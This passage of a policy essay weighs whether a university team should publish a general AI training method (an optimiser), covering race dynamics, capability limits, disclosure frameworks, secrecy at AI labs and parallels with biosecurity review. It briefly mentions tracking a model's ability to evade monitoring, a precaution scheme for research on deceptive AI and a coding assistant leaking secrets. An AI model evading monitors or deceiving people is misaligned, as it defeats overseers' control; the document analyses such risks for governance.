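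In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes *Racing to Ruin*, a mathematical study of this problem by researchers at MIT and Columbia. In their model, two firms develop a technology, and as it advances, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes more likely. If the firms have little trust in each other, they race until the disaster happens. With more trust, they may either stop immediately or still race. Learning about a rival's actions sooner doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

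A simpler calculation shows why trust matters. Let S be the value to a firm if both stop, K the value if both keep racing, and A the value if it stops alone. If p is the chance that the rival will follow, stopping first is better when

pS + (1 − p)A > K, or p > (K − A)/(S − A)

With S = 10, K = 4 and A = 1, the firm should stop if it thinks the rival is more than one-third likely to follow. Two large companies might reach that level of trust by allowing inspections. A university team has thousands of potential rivals and can't monitor them, and few would notice if it stopped. Its share of any collective duty is therefore more plausibly to support a common arrangement than to stop its own research alone.

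Restraint would also delay the benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease a few years before researchers found a cure, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Suppose that delaying AI costs 100,000 lives a month in late cures, and that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. A five-month delay costs 500,000 lives, so it is worth accepting if it reduces the chance of the catastrophe by more than

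500,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 16,000

This apparently strong case for restraint depends on a probability that nobody can measure nearly that precisely. Withholding one optimiser might reduce the risk by 1 in 10,000 or by 1 in 10 million, or increase it by slowing safety research. Such calculations support slowing the whole field much more than withholding any particular paper, provided that slowing the field would give people useful time.

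### Speeding up protection instead

Differential technology development is a compromise between racing and stopping. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. In the earlier example, finishing the safeguards in 18 months instead of 24 would close the gap without delaying anything.

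In Fist and Khan's version, the government would set definite thresholds for which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, then encourage companies to move people and compute to other work. That work would include building applied tools like AlphaFold, making AI systems easier to control, and strengthening society's defences, for instance by repairing flaws in widely used software. They believe this could spread the benefits of AI more widely than if the leading companies concentrate on improving their own models.

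The approach is easiest to apply to work that clearly favours either attackers or defenders. Patching software is mostly protective, though Fist and Khan acknowledge that biology offers fewer such fixes. An optimiser helps attackers and defenders equally, but a funder could still decide that the next grant for better optimisers would do more good if spent on monitoring research. Redirecting grants in this way seems the most reasonable form of the duty of restraint, because it affects what researchers work on next and doesn't require anyone to predict the consequences of a finished result. But if safety and capability are as intertwined as Pachocki thinks, some of the monitoring research will also make models more capable.

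### Limits on models

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not propose where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

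Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity is e^L, where L is a language model's average prediction error. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments of text.

A limit on error deals with the optimiser much better than a limit on compute does. If the permitted error corresponds to a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods, a developer with the optimiser reaches it at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and must stop there. The optimiser saves money but doesn't let anyone exceed the error limit, whereas it would weaken a compute limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commentator who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since gains in efficiency seem to be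 a very large part of the recent acceleration.

Perplexity is a flawed measure too, partly because companies divide text into fragments differently. If a model's total error on a word is 2, it scores 2 when the word is one fragment and an average of 1 when it is two. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Measuring error per character would remove this distortion, but companies also test on different texts.

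Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes shared measures but finds three drawbacks in using pretraining error as a limit, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 details in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). First, pretraining error doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same error, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower error than o3, so a limit would have stopped it first, even though it scored 137 to o3's 149. Second, developers could easily make the error look worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to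 produce misbehaviour. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) takes from Anthropic's reply the point that companies held at a limit could also spend the time finding better training methods. When the limit rose, they could use all of those methods at once, and capability might jump. A limit on models could therefore lead companies to work more on general methods.

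Amodei's proposed "speed limit" applies more directly to research. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. If self-improvement takes six more generations of models, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total only 84 days, or about 18 months if each lasted 90 days. Even a 90-day wait would only prevent the newest model from searching for an optimiser, while people and older models could continue.

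None of these proposals would stop the university team from publishing, which is mostly an advantage. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and inspectors can test a model before anyone uses it, while the effect of a paper depends on thousands of later decisions. A limit on models would also let the hospital group train a cheaper diagnostic system. But the limit has to apply to everyone who can train a model that reaches it, and each new general method adds to their number. After the eight gains in the earlier example, a developer with one-sixteenth of the largest company's budget could train a model that nobody could afford to train at the start, and inspectors would have to watch that developer too.

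## Whether to publish or withhold a general method

Even with limits on powerful models, the university team could post its optimiser online the day it finished the paper. It could also publish the idea without the code, share both with a few people it trusts, or tell nobody. Publication is the only one of these choices that the team can't reverse.

Shevlane and Dafoe propose comparing the options by asking whether publishing a result would, on balance, increase or reduce deliberate misuse, since the same paper can help both people planning an attack and people trying to prevent one.

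### What attackers and defenders gain

On the attackers' side, the first factor is counterfactual possession, the chance that they would get the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves or learn it from other attackers, so one skilled group can supply many unskilled ones. The second factor is whether they can absorb and apply the knowledge, which requires noticing the paper, understanding it and having whatever else the attack needs. Defensive work can also help attackers, because forgers can learn what to avoid from a published design for detecting fake text.

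The same two factors apply to defenders. A paper may give them a technical insight or only alert them to a danger, but an alert helps little if the danger was already obvious. What they can do about the danger also depends on how many people would start working on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how much it would cost to spread.

Master-key locks show why the last two matter. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system by hand in every building that had one. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Building owners now knew about the weakness, but most could do little about it.

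These factors account for the "Goldilocks zone" of middling ability, where publication helps people most. Let a be the chance that someone can apply a published result, and d the chance that they would have obtained it without the publication. Their gain is then roughly

a × (1 − d)

In an example with invented figures, a beginner with a = 0.05 and d = 0 gains 0.05, and an expert laboratory with a = 1 and d = 0.9 gains 0.1. A competent group with a = 0.7 and d = 0.1 gains 0.63, far more than the beginner or the laboratory.

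There are exceptions at both ends of the range of skill. If only a handful of scientists could have made a discovery, d is close to 0 even for expert laboratories, and those laboratories gain most. If the publication is a ready-made program for breaking into computers, a is close to 1 for beginners, who then gain as much as anyone.

### Why society is hard to patch

Computer security has a strong tradition of disclosure, and AI researchers have borrowed its arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments suit software better than AI. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users.

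Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no software update can change. A company could run a detector on every call, but that would require surveillance and a lot of computation, and it would raise false alarms about genuine callers. Telling the public to distrust what they hear and read is easier, but it may lead them to distrust true information as well.

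Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research. They argue from examples rather than measurements, so "significant" could cover a wide range. The contrast with computer security is weaker for AI that finds software flaws, because programmers can patch those flaws. But it holds well for impersonation and disinformation, the misuses that worried people most when OpenAI announced GPT-2.

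### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but withheld the weights of its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security.

Critics of OpenAI's delay borrowed from the same field. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, so that researchers could study the threat and learn to detect such text. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay by saying that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a model in full, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. He favored release whether or not the models were dangerous, so his position can't have been a response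 to the danger.

Two master's students at Brown University made the most practical objection to the partial release of GPT-2 by building and publishing their own version. They wanted to show that partial release was futile because a malicious group could do the same. They showed that people with their skills and access to computing could reproduce the model. Many spammers and fraudsters had neither, and the finished weights would have helped them more than anything else.

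Among defenders, large platforms such as Facebook could have built similar models themselves, so they needed the release less than small research groups did. Grover was useful for detecting machine-written articles, but after its makers filtered out the ones it caught, the rest were harder to detect without retraining the detector on many new examples.

OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That could be because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the model was too weak to ever be much of a threat. Either way, the release showed that a developer could withhold one part of a project and publish the rest.

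### The same factors for an optimiser

| Factor | GPT-2's largest weights in 2019 | The optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Skilled ones, probably | Probably, once other teams find similar savings |
| Could they use it? | Yes, with modest skill and hardware | Only if they train models |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Large platforms, probably | Large developers, probably |
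| Would more people work on a defence? | Yes, on detecting machine-written text | Hardly, since it reveals no particular weakness |
| Does a defence exist, and can it spread? | Detectors, which are imperfect and costly to use | Only safeguards on the models people train |

The optimiser gives attackers less immediate help than GPT-2's weights did, but it also gives defenders less to work with, because they can't patch against cheaper training. Defenders can use the optimiser to train better detectors for the same money, and attackers who can afford to train models can use it to evade those detectors. The net effect is probably small, and it is unclear which side benefits more.

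Partial release, which was feasible for GPT-2, doesn't help much for a general method, because almost anyone able to train a large model could use the paper to write the code themselves.

The framework also leaves out the two considerations that matter most for an optimiser. The first is the danger that general progress might advance faster than safeguards, which it omits because it covers only deliberate misuse. An appendix suggests extending it to careless users, but it would still exclude unemployment and military instability. The second is the benefits unrelated to security, such as economic growth, better science and the hospital group's cheaper diagnostic model. Shevlane and Dafoe say that their analysis should be only one input to a decision. It was a large input for GPT-2, but for a general method it may matter less than either of the two considerations it omits.

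### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

The team's strongest argument for publishing is that another group will soon publish the same method, which is often true. If 20 other groups each have an independent 10% chance of finding and publishing the method within a year, withholding it has only about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of delaying its publication by at least a year.

Shevlane and Dafoe still want researchers to leave this consideration out and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose ten teams all have the same harmful result. Each team would gain a little credit by publishing and expects at least one of the others to publish. Every team can then reason that its own paper adds no harm, so all ten publish and the harm happens. If each had asked which rule it wanted everyone to follow, all ten would have withheld the result.

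This reply is good when the teams know one another or have some way to agree on a rule, but weaker when they don't. A team that withholds its result while nine others publish loses the credit and prevents nothing, and may deny people some benefits in the meantime. The excuse shouldn't settle the matter, but the likely behaviour of others still affects how much good one team can do by withholding its result.

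For the optimiser, asking about the whole field also raises the stakes on both sides, because the decision now covers much more than a single gain of 1.5×. If everyone stopped publishing general methods, people who depend on public research could lose much of the yearly 2.7× gain that Ho and colleagues estimated. Large companies would keep using their private methods, so their lead would grow. The team could reasonably want a rule of restraint that covered those companies and reject one that covered only universities.

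### The most optimistic team decides

Rival researchers may publish a harmful result even if they all mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. Because only one member needs to act, the most optimistic member effectively decides for the group, and that member is the most likely to have overestimated the action's value.

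Suppose that publishing a method would do harm worth 1 unit. Each team estimates the value of publishing, and its estimate misses the true value of −1 by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single team then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. With n teams, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.16)ⁿ

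This is about 58% for five teams and 82% for ten, although no team has become any more careless.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should try to act as the group would. They can share their evidence before anyone acts, or follow the majority. If five teams published only when at least three were in favour, the chance of the mistake would fall to 3%. A team that can't consult the others can instead require a higher estimate before publishing. Five teams that each published only when their estimate was above about +0.8 would together make the mistake about as often as one team acting alone.

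The calculation assumes that the teams' errors are independent. Teams that read the same papers and share the same enthusiasms will tend to make the same mistakes, so the number of teams matters less, but a majority vote is also less reliable. The curse applies to vetoes too. If publishing would really do 1 unit of good and any of five teams could veto it, the chance of a wrongful veto would again be 58%. Giving every cautious person a veto would block a lot of useful research.

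The inventors of the optimiser don't know who else has found the method, so they can't hold a vote among everyone who has it on whether to publish. They could describe it privately to a few people outside the team, preferably including someone who worries about faster progress, and ask whether those people would publish it. That would correct for the team's enthusiasm for its own work. It would not stop a less cautious team elsewhere from publishing, and a field with thousands of researchers probably has such a team.

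### How a method leaks

If the team withheld the optimiser, it would also have to keep it secret. RAND, an American research organisation, studied this problem with 20 security and AI experts. Its report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, including optimisers such as Adam.

A method is harder to protect than model weights. A thief who wants the weights has to copy an enormous file, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers, whereas a method exists in code, notes, slides and people's heads. Participants in RAND's workshop said that some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They worried most about people: employees who talk too freely at conferences, spies who draw them out with friendly questions, and former staff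 who take what they know to a new job, perhaps without realising that some of it is secret. A company's own AI coding assistant, if it has access to all the company's software, might also suggest a secret method to someone who isn't supposed to see it.

An optimiser is one of the hardest methods to keep secret. It is small, it works on many kinds of model, and everyone who runs training needs access to it. Its one advantage is that outsiders can't easily tell from a finished model which update rule produced it.

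Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Each level adds to the ones below it and to separate measures that protect model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget for one operation | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
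| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Encrypted devices, staff training, sharing only with teams that need to know |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Up to $1 million | Formal compartments with codewords, monitoring of staff, no personal devices |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | Up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, two-person access, travel rules, review of publications |
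| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Shielded buildings, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Compartments are central to the scheme because they limit what any one person can reveal. In one example, a researcher who studies data wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different datasets. At level 3, she receives a summary that leaves out the recipe. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, and a courier carries the summary between two buildings. Research under these conditions would be slow, and the experts disagreed about whether the protection is worth it.

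The university team could manage security level 2. Level 3 would be difficult because students use their own laptops and visitors come and go. Levels 4 and 5 can take years to prepare, while the rest of the field may match the optimiser's saving in about five months. Heavy security makes more sense for a company protecting hundreds of methods than for a university protecting one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to say which methods should be secret. They call the wider question of whether to spread or control such knowledge "highly contested" and leave each organisation to weigh a method's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. Their security measures work equally well for dangerous methods and merely profitable ones. Leaving the choice to each organisation is sensible for a security manual, but it means that a company can follow the whole scheme and protect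 only what makes money.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google published the transformer in 2017, and its competitors built their businesses on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had become much more guarded about publishing. Researchers needed several approvals before publishing and faced a six-month embargo on some papers, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* adds that the embargo covered "strategic" papers on generative AI. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats the newspaper's quotation from one researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

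The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. DeepMind said it remained committed to advancing research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests, which nearly confirms the main point.

Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, was franker in January 2026, when he told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant companies couldn't share some work as openly as before. He called this a shame but understandable. He also thought that less sharing was one of the things slowing AI down, and that a slower pace might be good. People at other leading laboratories told Albergotti that secrecy made no difference, because staff change jobs so quickly that companies might as well publish.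 Neither side offered figures. RAND's account of leaks supports the second view, at least for ideas that someone can carry to a new employer, but a six-month delay could still matter to a university whose researchers don't hear about new work this way.

Most AI start-ups publish little research. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his team studied all 317 private AI companies that had been worth over $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, according to the Chinese news site 科学网's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026). The count understates how much these companies disclose because it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many of them prefer. One researcher in the article says a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, but an AI company usually gains little from disclosure. Google, for example,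 patented parts of the transformer but nobody paid to use them.

### Commercial secrecy and restraint for safety

A company that keeps a better optimiser secret for commercial reasons still uses it to improve its own models. If the worry is that capability is growing too quickly, this secrecy helps only by slowing the company's rivals. Restraint for safety would also limit the company's own use of the method, or at least hold the method back until safeguards were ready. Nothing in the reports about DeepMind suggests that it stopped using the methods it embargoed.

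The two motives also lead companies to hide different things. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former DeepMind researchers said the company held back work showing its own models performing worse than others, as well as work revealing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Safety can justify a delay in publishing a weakness, as with software flaws, but it doesn't justify hiding an unflattering comparison, since customers and regulators need to know which models perform badly.

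When AI companies hold something back for safety, it is usually a model rather than a method. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies feared some models were too unsafe to release. A company that shelves such a model can still use the methods that produced it to build the next one.

Motives are harder to separate in safety research, because a technique that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. *On closed-door AI safety research* calls withholding safety research for commercial reasons "safety hoarding". A company might keep a safety technique private to look like the only responsible laboratory, or to avoid criticism for publishing an expensive technique and then not using it. The post says that much of this is speculation and that lack of time may explain most unpublished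 work. But a former OpenAI employee wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished, and another described pushback against research that drew attention to extreme risks. A colleague still at OpenAI said that the company did publish most of its work on such risks. Anthropic staff described a policy of publishing safety research, though not all of it, even at some commercial cost.

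### What outsiders can no longer check

When laboratories publish less, outside researchers have to guess what the companies already know. They may repeat work that a company finished a year earlier, or neglect an important problem because they assume someone inside is working on it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that openness also lets outsiders see which projects a laboratory is pursuing, which they need to know to hold it to account. A government would also find it hard to tell how fast training was improving if the largest gains were secret.

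Employees could fill some of the gap by speaking publicly, but their contracts may prevent it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff over legally binding limits on what they may say. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google responded that it doesn't apply the limits to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones. Staff with older contracts still want theirs changed.

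Confidential audits are a possible compromise. Outside experts would see a company's unpublished safety research, promise not to reveal the details, and certify whether the company was sharing enough of what others needed. Auditors could also report how much a company's private general methods had improved performance, without describing the methods. But audits are useful to the public only if auditors can publish unwelcome conclusions. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (recounted in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Protecting trade secrets is a fair reason to remove an update rule from an evaluator's report, but not to remove the finding that a company's models are improving faster than its safeguards.

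## Where the comparison with biosecurity holds and where it fails

A biologist unsure whether a project is too dangerous can ask a university committee, which works from a written definition of dangerous research. The team with the optimiser has neither. Grinbaum and Adomaitis have tried to supply the definition by rewriting biosecurity's seven categories of worrying experiment for language models. If their version works, machine learning could adopt rules that biologists have spent two decades revising.

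### Seven categories, rewritten

The NSABB identified the seven categories in 2007, and they closely resemble the seven outcomes in the 2026 American policy. They help a reviewer because most biology falls outside them. A study of how bacteria digest sugar, for example, is unlikely to make a vaccine fail. A rewritten category should likewise exclude most research on language models.

One of the original biosecurity categories covers experiments that make an agent more harmful. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's version for language models refers to malicious activities, such as spreading disinformation, that people can carry out with a model. Any good language model can write propaganda, so a model built to summarise contracts might also qualify. The category would be selective if it covered only research on those activities, such as a paper on writing more persuasive propaganda.

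The category on defeating immunity or vaccines becomes a warning that language models have improved much faster than the tools for checking content, such as fact-checking software and watermarks (hidden marks that identify machine-written text). This warning describes the state of the whole field, which no single project brought about. A narrower version could have covered research on removing watermarks.

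The category on helping an agent to spread carries over better. Its machine-learning version covers techniques for hiding malicious code from security systems, a recognisable subject that most researchers never touch. However, it also includes models' ability to produce text faster than people can control, which is true of all models.

The strangest change is to host range, the set of species that an agent can infect. Grinbaum and Adomaitis replace it with the falling cost of copying and adapting models, so a category about possible victims becomes one about people who could misuse the technology. This category covers the optimiser more clearly than the others do, since cheaper training lets more people train models. But cheaper chips and free programming courses also let more people train models, so the category gives a reviewer no particular reason to examine an optimiser.

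Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on large language models can count as dual-use research of concern, though they don't want to prohibit it. They think the label would have political value because it would show that society takes the technology seriously. That may be so, but biosecurity officials created the "of concern" category to separate a small amount of research from the rest. A label that covers the whole field can't help a reviewer decide which of two papers to examine first.

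Their practical recommendations are more selective. They want developers to test models for abuse, check the quality of training data and watermark what models produce. These measures apply to a trained model, its data or its output, whereas an optimiser has no training data to check and no output to watermark.

### Criteria for forbidden knowledge

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, starts from the knowledge itself and asks when it is too dangerous to share. Drawing on frameworks for other dual-use technologies, Hagendorff proposes five things to assess:

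- how much harm the knowledge could cause
- how soon people could use it to cause harm
- how easily they could get it
- how much skill they would need
- whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse

These criteria work fairly well for a finished application. One of Hagendorff's examples is Pluribus, a program that beat professional players at six-player poker in 2019. Its developers published an outline of the algorithm but kept the full code private, to protect poker players and online poker companies. A reviewer could say who might lose money and how, and could also see a reason to withhold the code, since a cheat would need much less skill with the complete program than with an outline.

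For the optimiser, the possible harm ranges from none to catastrophic, depending on what other people train. The reviewer can say that the method will be easy to get and that using it takes some skill, but this is true of most published algorithms. Hagendorff doesn't say how to combine the five answers into a decision, so a reviewer who can't judge the size of the harm wouldn't know how to reach one.

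Hagendorff rejects restrictions on foundational research because most machine learning has countless uses. He considers limits reasonable only for very specific applied subjects, such as synthetic media, and thinks even those would reduce scientific freedom. Grinbaum and Adomaitis's approach covers nearly the whole field and Hagendorff's leaves out its foundations, so neither shows how to decide which general methods deserve review.

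### A harm that a reviewer can name

American biosecurity reviewers can ask whether a project might make a particular biological agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A reviewer can ask equally specific questions about some machine learning research. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes four levels of precaution for research on AI systems that deceive people, modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for microbes.

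The scheme scores a project on how many ethical principles its misuse could compromise, how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The worst single score sets the project's level. A game tutorial that fools players and immediately tells them so needs only ordinary documentation. At the third level, researchers must develop ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the system. The top level covers systems designed to evade detection or cause irreversible harm, and it requires researchers to notify regulators, get an outside security audit and limit publication.

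The scheme is workable because a reviewer knows what deception is and can ask what a particular system does. The same scoring rule would be useless for general methods. A popular optimiser could affect everyone who uses AI, so it would get the worst score for the number of people affected, which alone would put it in the top level.

A rule for general methods could instead name a measurable outcome, such as a compute-equivalent gain of 10 or more. This rule would be clear and would exempt the university team's gain of 1.5. But six gains of that size multiply to about 11 if they combine fully, so six exempt papers could together exceed the threshold. Researchers might also have measured the gain only on small models. Above all, the rule would measure progress rather than harm, so it makes sense only if general progress is itself the hazard.

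### A stage that people can contain

A dangerous virus must physically exist before it can infect anyone, so people can lock the freezer, filter the air and limit who enters the building. This is still true when software helps design the virus. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, and the companies that make DNA can screen their orders.

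Laboratory skill is another barrier. The same review describes a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based biosecurity tasks, however, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. So far, AI seems to have helped much more with digital work than with physical work, and physical work is easier to contain.

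That advantage may not last. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will bring more hobbyists, newcomers and poorly funded laboratories into advanced biology, some of them working at the margins of standard safety rules. They may mean no harm, but inspectors will find them harder to track.

Developing an optimiser involves no physical stage comparable to laboratory work in virology. Its inventors can test it on ordinary computers and describe the finished method in a few lines of text. The hazard also arises later than in virology, where a technician can catch the virus during the experiment.

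The closest equivalent to a containment laboratory in machine learning is the data centre where a company carries out a large training run. Governments could require inspections there, which would close part of the gap with biosecurity. The duties would fall on developers and data centre operators, not on the researchers who devise methods. The inspections would also miss more models as training became cheaper.

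### Funding and committees

Grinbaum and Adomaitis admit that the threat of losing federal money has little force in language model research, because private companies pay for most of the work. A public funder's similar rules for research into training methods might bind the university team but not the large AI company that adopts its optimiser. That would restrict the wrong party, since the company has far more compute and can use a new method immediately.

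Rules that depend on who funds the research can miss private laboratories. Biosecurity has this problem too, though on a smaller scale than machine learning. Legislation could fix it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for biological data that would apply to all scientists, whoever funds them.

Biologists also have university committees to review their work. Much machine learning research takes place in companies, which Hagendorff points out have no standard academic publication process. Academics can also avoid review by using a preprint server such as arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Hagendorff reports that when mathematicians were asked about publishing a dangerous algorithm, such as one for breaking encryption, a typical answer was "I would publish it on arXiv immediately."

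A government could require large laboratories to set up committees, or create the state AI agency that Hagendorff recommends. Biology offers some lessons on how to run them. Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral body that is neither hostile to scientists nor responsible for funding them, with a guaranteed timetable and a right of appeal. They also want rules clear enough that local committees have little to interpret. They consider the test in existing policy, whether a more infectious pathogen is "reasonably anticipated", too vague for many reviewers to apply consistently.

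A committee for general methods would face a harder version of that problem. Reviewers of a virus experiment know which virus it is and what the scientists plan to change, but reviewers of the optimiser would have to guess who might use it. Writing a question that the committee could answer would be much harder than setting up the committee.

### The number of projects

The 2025 suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research affected about 40 projects. By contrast, the preprint server arXiv received 42,152 papers in October 2026 alone, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). That total includes fields such as physics and mathematics, so only some of the papers present general training methods.

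Even a small share of papers would be a lot to review. If one in ten qualified, a share invented for illustration, reviewers would receive about 4,200 a month. At ten hours each, that is 42,000 hours, or full-time work for about 260 experts. The AI industry could afford their salaries, but many of the people qualified to review the papers are busy writing them. Reviewers would also spend most of their time on methods that had little effect or that nobody ever used.

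Reviewers could reduce the number of methods they examine by considering only those that developers had tested in very large training runs. Few organisations can afford such tests, so the number might be manageable. But this would leave out an optimiser that a university team had tested only at a small scale, even if it later worked just as well at a large one. Review is therefore feasible only if it excludes most of the places where a general method might first appear.

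AI tools made specifically for biology are easier to count. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 1,107 of them across 76 countries and examined 57 leading ones in detail. A small office could keep such a list up to date, but it couldn't control everything on the list because 61.5% of the tools the analysis classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

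### An investigator who can answer for the work

American biosecurity policy requires applicants to name their key personnel, which it defines as "individuals who contribute in a substantive, measurable way". This requirement and the principal investigator's written attestation both assume that people plan the experiments and understand what they are planning.

This assumption is becoming less reliable in machine learning as AI leads more of the research. Suppose an engineer has 200 AI agents spend a weekend looking for faster ways to train models, and one of them finds the optimiser. The engineer didn't propose the experiment that led to it and may need time to understand the result.

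A rule could make the engineer or the company responsible for the agents' research, just as a professor is responsible for students' experiments. But the engineer still couldn't predict what the agents would find over a weekend. A more realistic rule would require the company to assess the findings before using or publishing them, much as biosecurity policy already requires for unexpected results.

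Biologists will soon face the same difficulty. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes systems that can plan experiments and carry them out with laboratory robots. If an AI system chooses the next mutation to test, a prediction that a scientist wrote six months earlier may be of little use.

Legislators could extend the rules to private laboratories, require committees and make someone responsible for automated research. Those changes would take political effort but are not conceptually difficult. The lack of a nameable harm is a more serious problem, because the committee doesn't know what to look for and the responsible person doesn't know what to declare.

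### What the 2026 policy does about computation

The 2026 United States policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if it develops models or software, or uses them to design new forms of biological agents. The exception is research that involves an "entity of concern". Such research includes work in a country of concern and work outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern.

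The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to create or modify an agent that came out of computational research, if the work would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. A scientist can therefore use federal money to design a more transmissible virus on a computer, but a request for federal money to make the virus comes under the policy, and the funding agency may have to refuse it.

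The policy's ban applies at the point where design turns into physical work, which is sensible because making a virus is much harder than describing one. But the policy's definition of "significant negative societal consequences" could include an "information hazard", meaning a danger that comes from knowledge itself. A computer-generated design for a dangerous virus is one example, yet the ban doesn't cover the computational work that produces it. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy doesn't give the group power to stop a project.

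The optimiser is even further outside the policy's scope, because a general training method is not life sciences research. The policy covers research on living organisms, viruses and their products, including computational biology. If a biologist later uses the optimiser to train a protein model, that project is life sciences research, but the policy still doesn't prohibit it as long as the work is done entirely on a computer and involves no entity of concern.

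### Testing what a biological model can do

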